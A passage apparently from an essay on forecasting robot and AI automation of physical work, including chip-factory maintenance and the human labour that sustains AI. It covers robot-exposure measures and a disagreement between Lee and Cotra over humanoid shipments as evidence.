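| Types of robot | Humanoids replace whole jobs | Specialized machines spread, each with a person nearby |
| Chip factories | Robots clean chambers and replace lasers | AI finds the faults, and technicians still fix them |
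| People needed to sustain AI | The number halves about every year | The number falls slowly, or people move from operating machines to repairing them |

Economists have begun to measure robots' ability to do physical work. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) maps robots' technical abilities onto the tasks in each occupation, and describes related work by Legate-Yang and Massenkoff that scores whether today's robots can do each physical task. Repeating such scores every year would show which repair tasks robots had become able to do. The scores would still overstate how many workers a ruler could dismiss, because a robot that has done a task once may not do it cheaply or reliably.

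Lee said that rapid growth in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would suggest he was wrong. Shipments more than quintupled in the year to mid-2026, so by that test he should already have moved somewhat toward Cotra's view. But most of those robots did not go to factories or warehouses. A better test would count only the robots that employers keep using after a trial. If far more than 20 companies have humanoids in regular production by the end of 2028, Gartner, and probably Lee, will have been too cautious.
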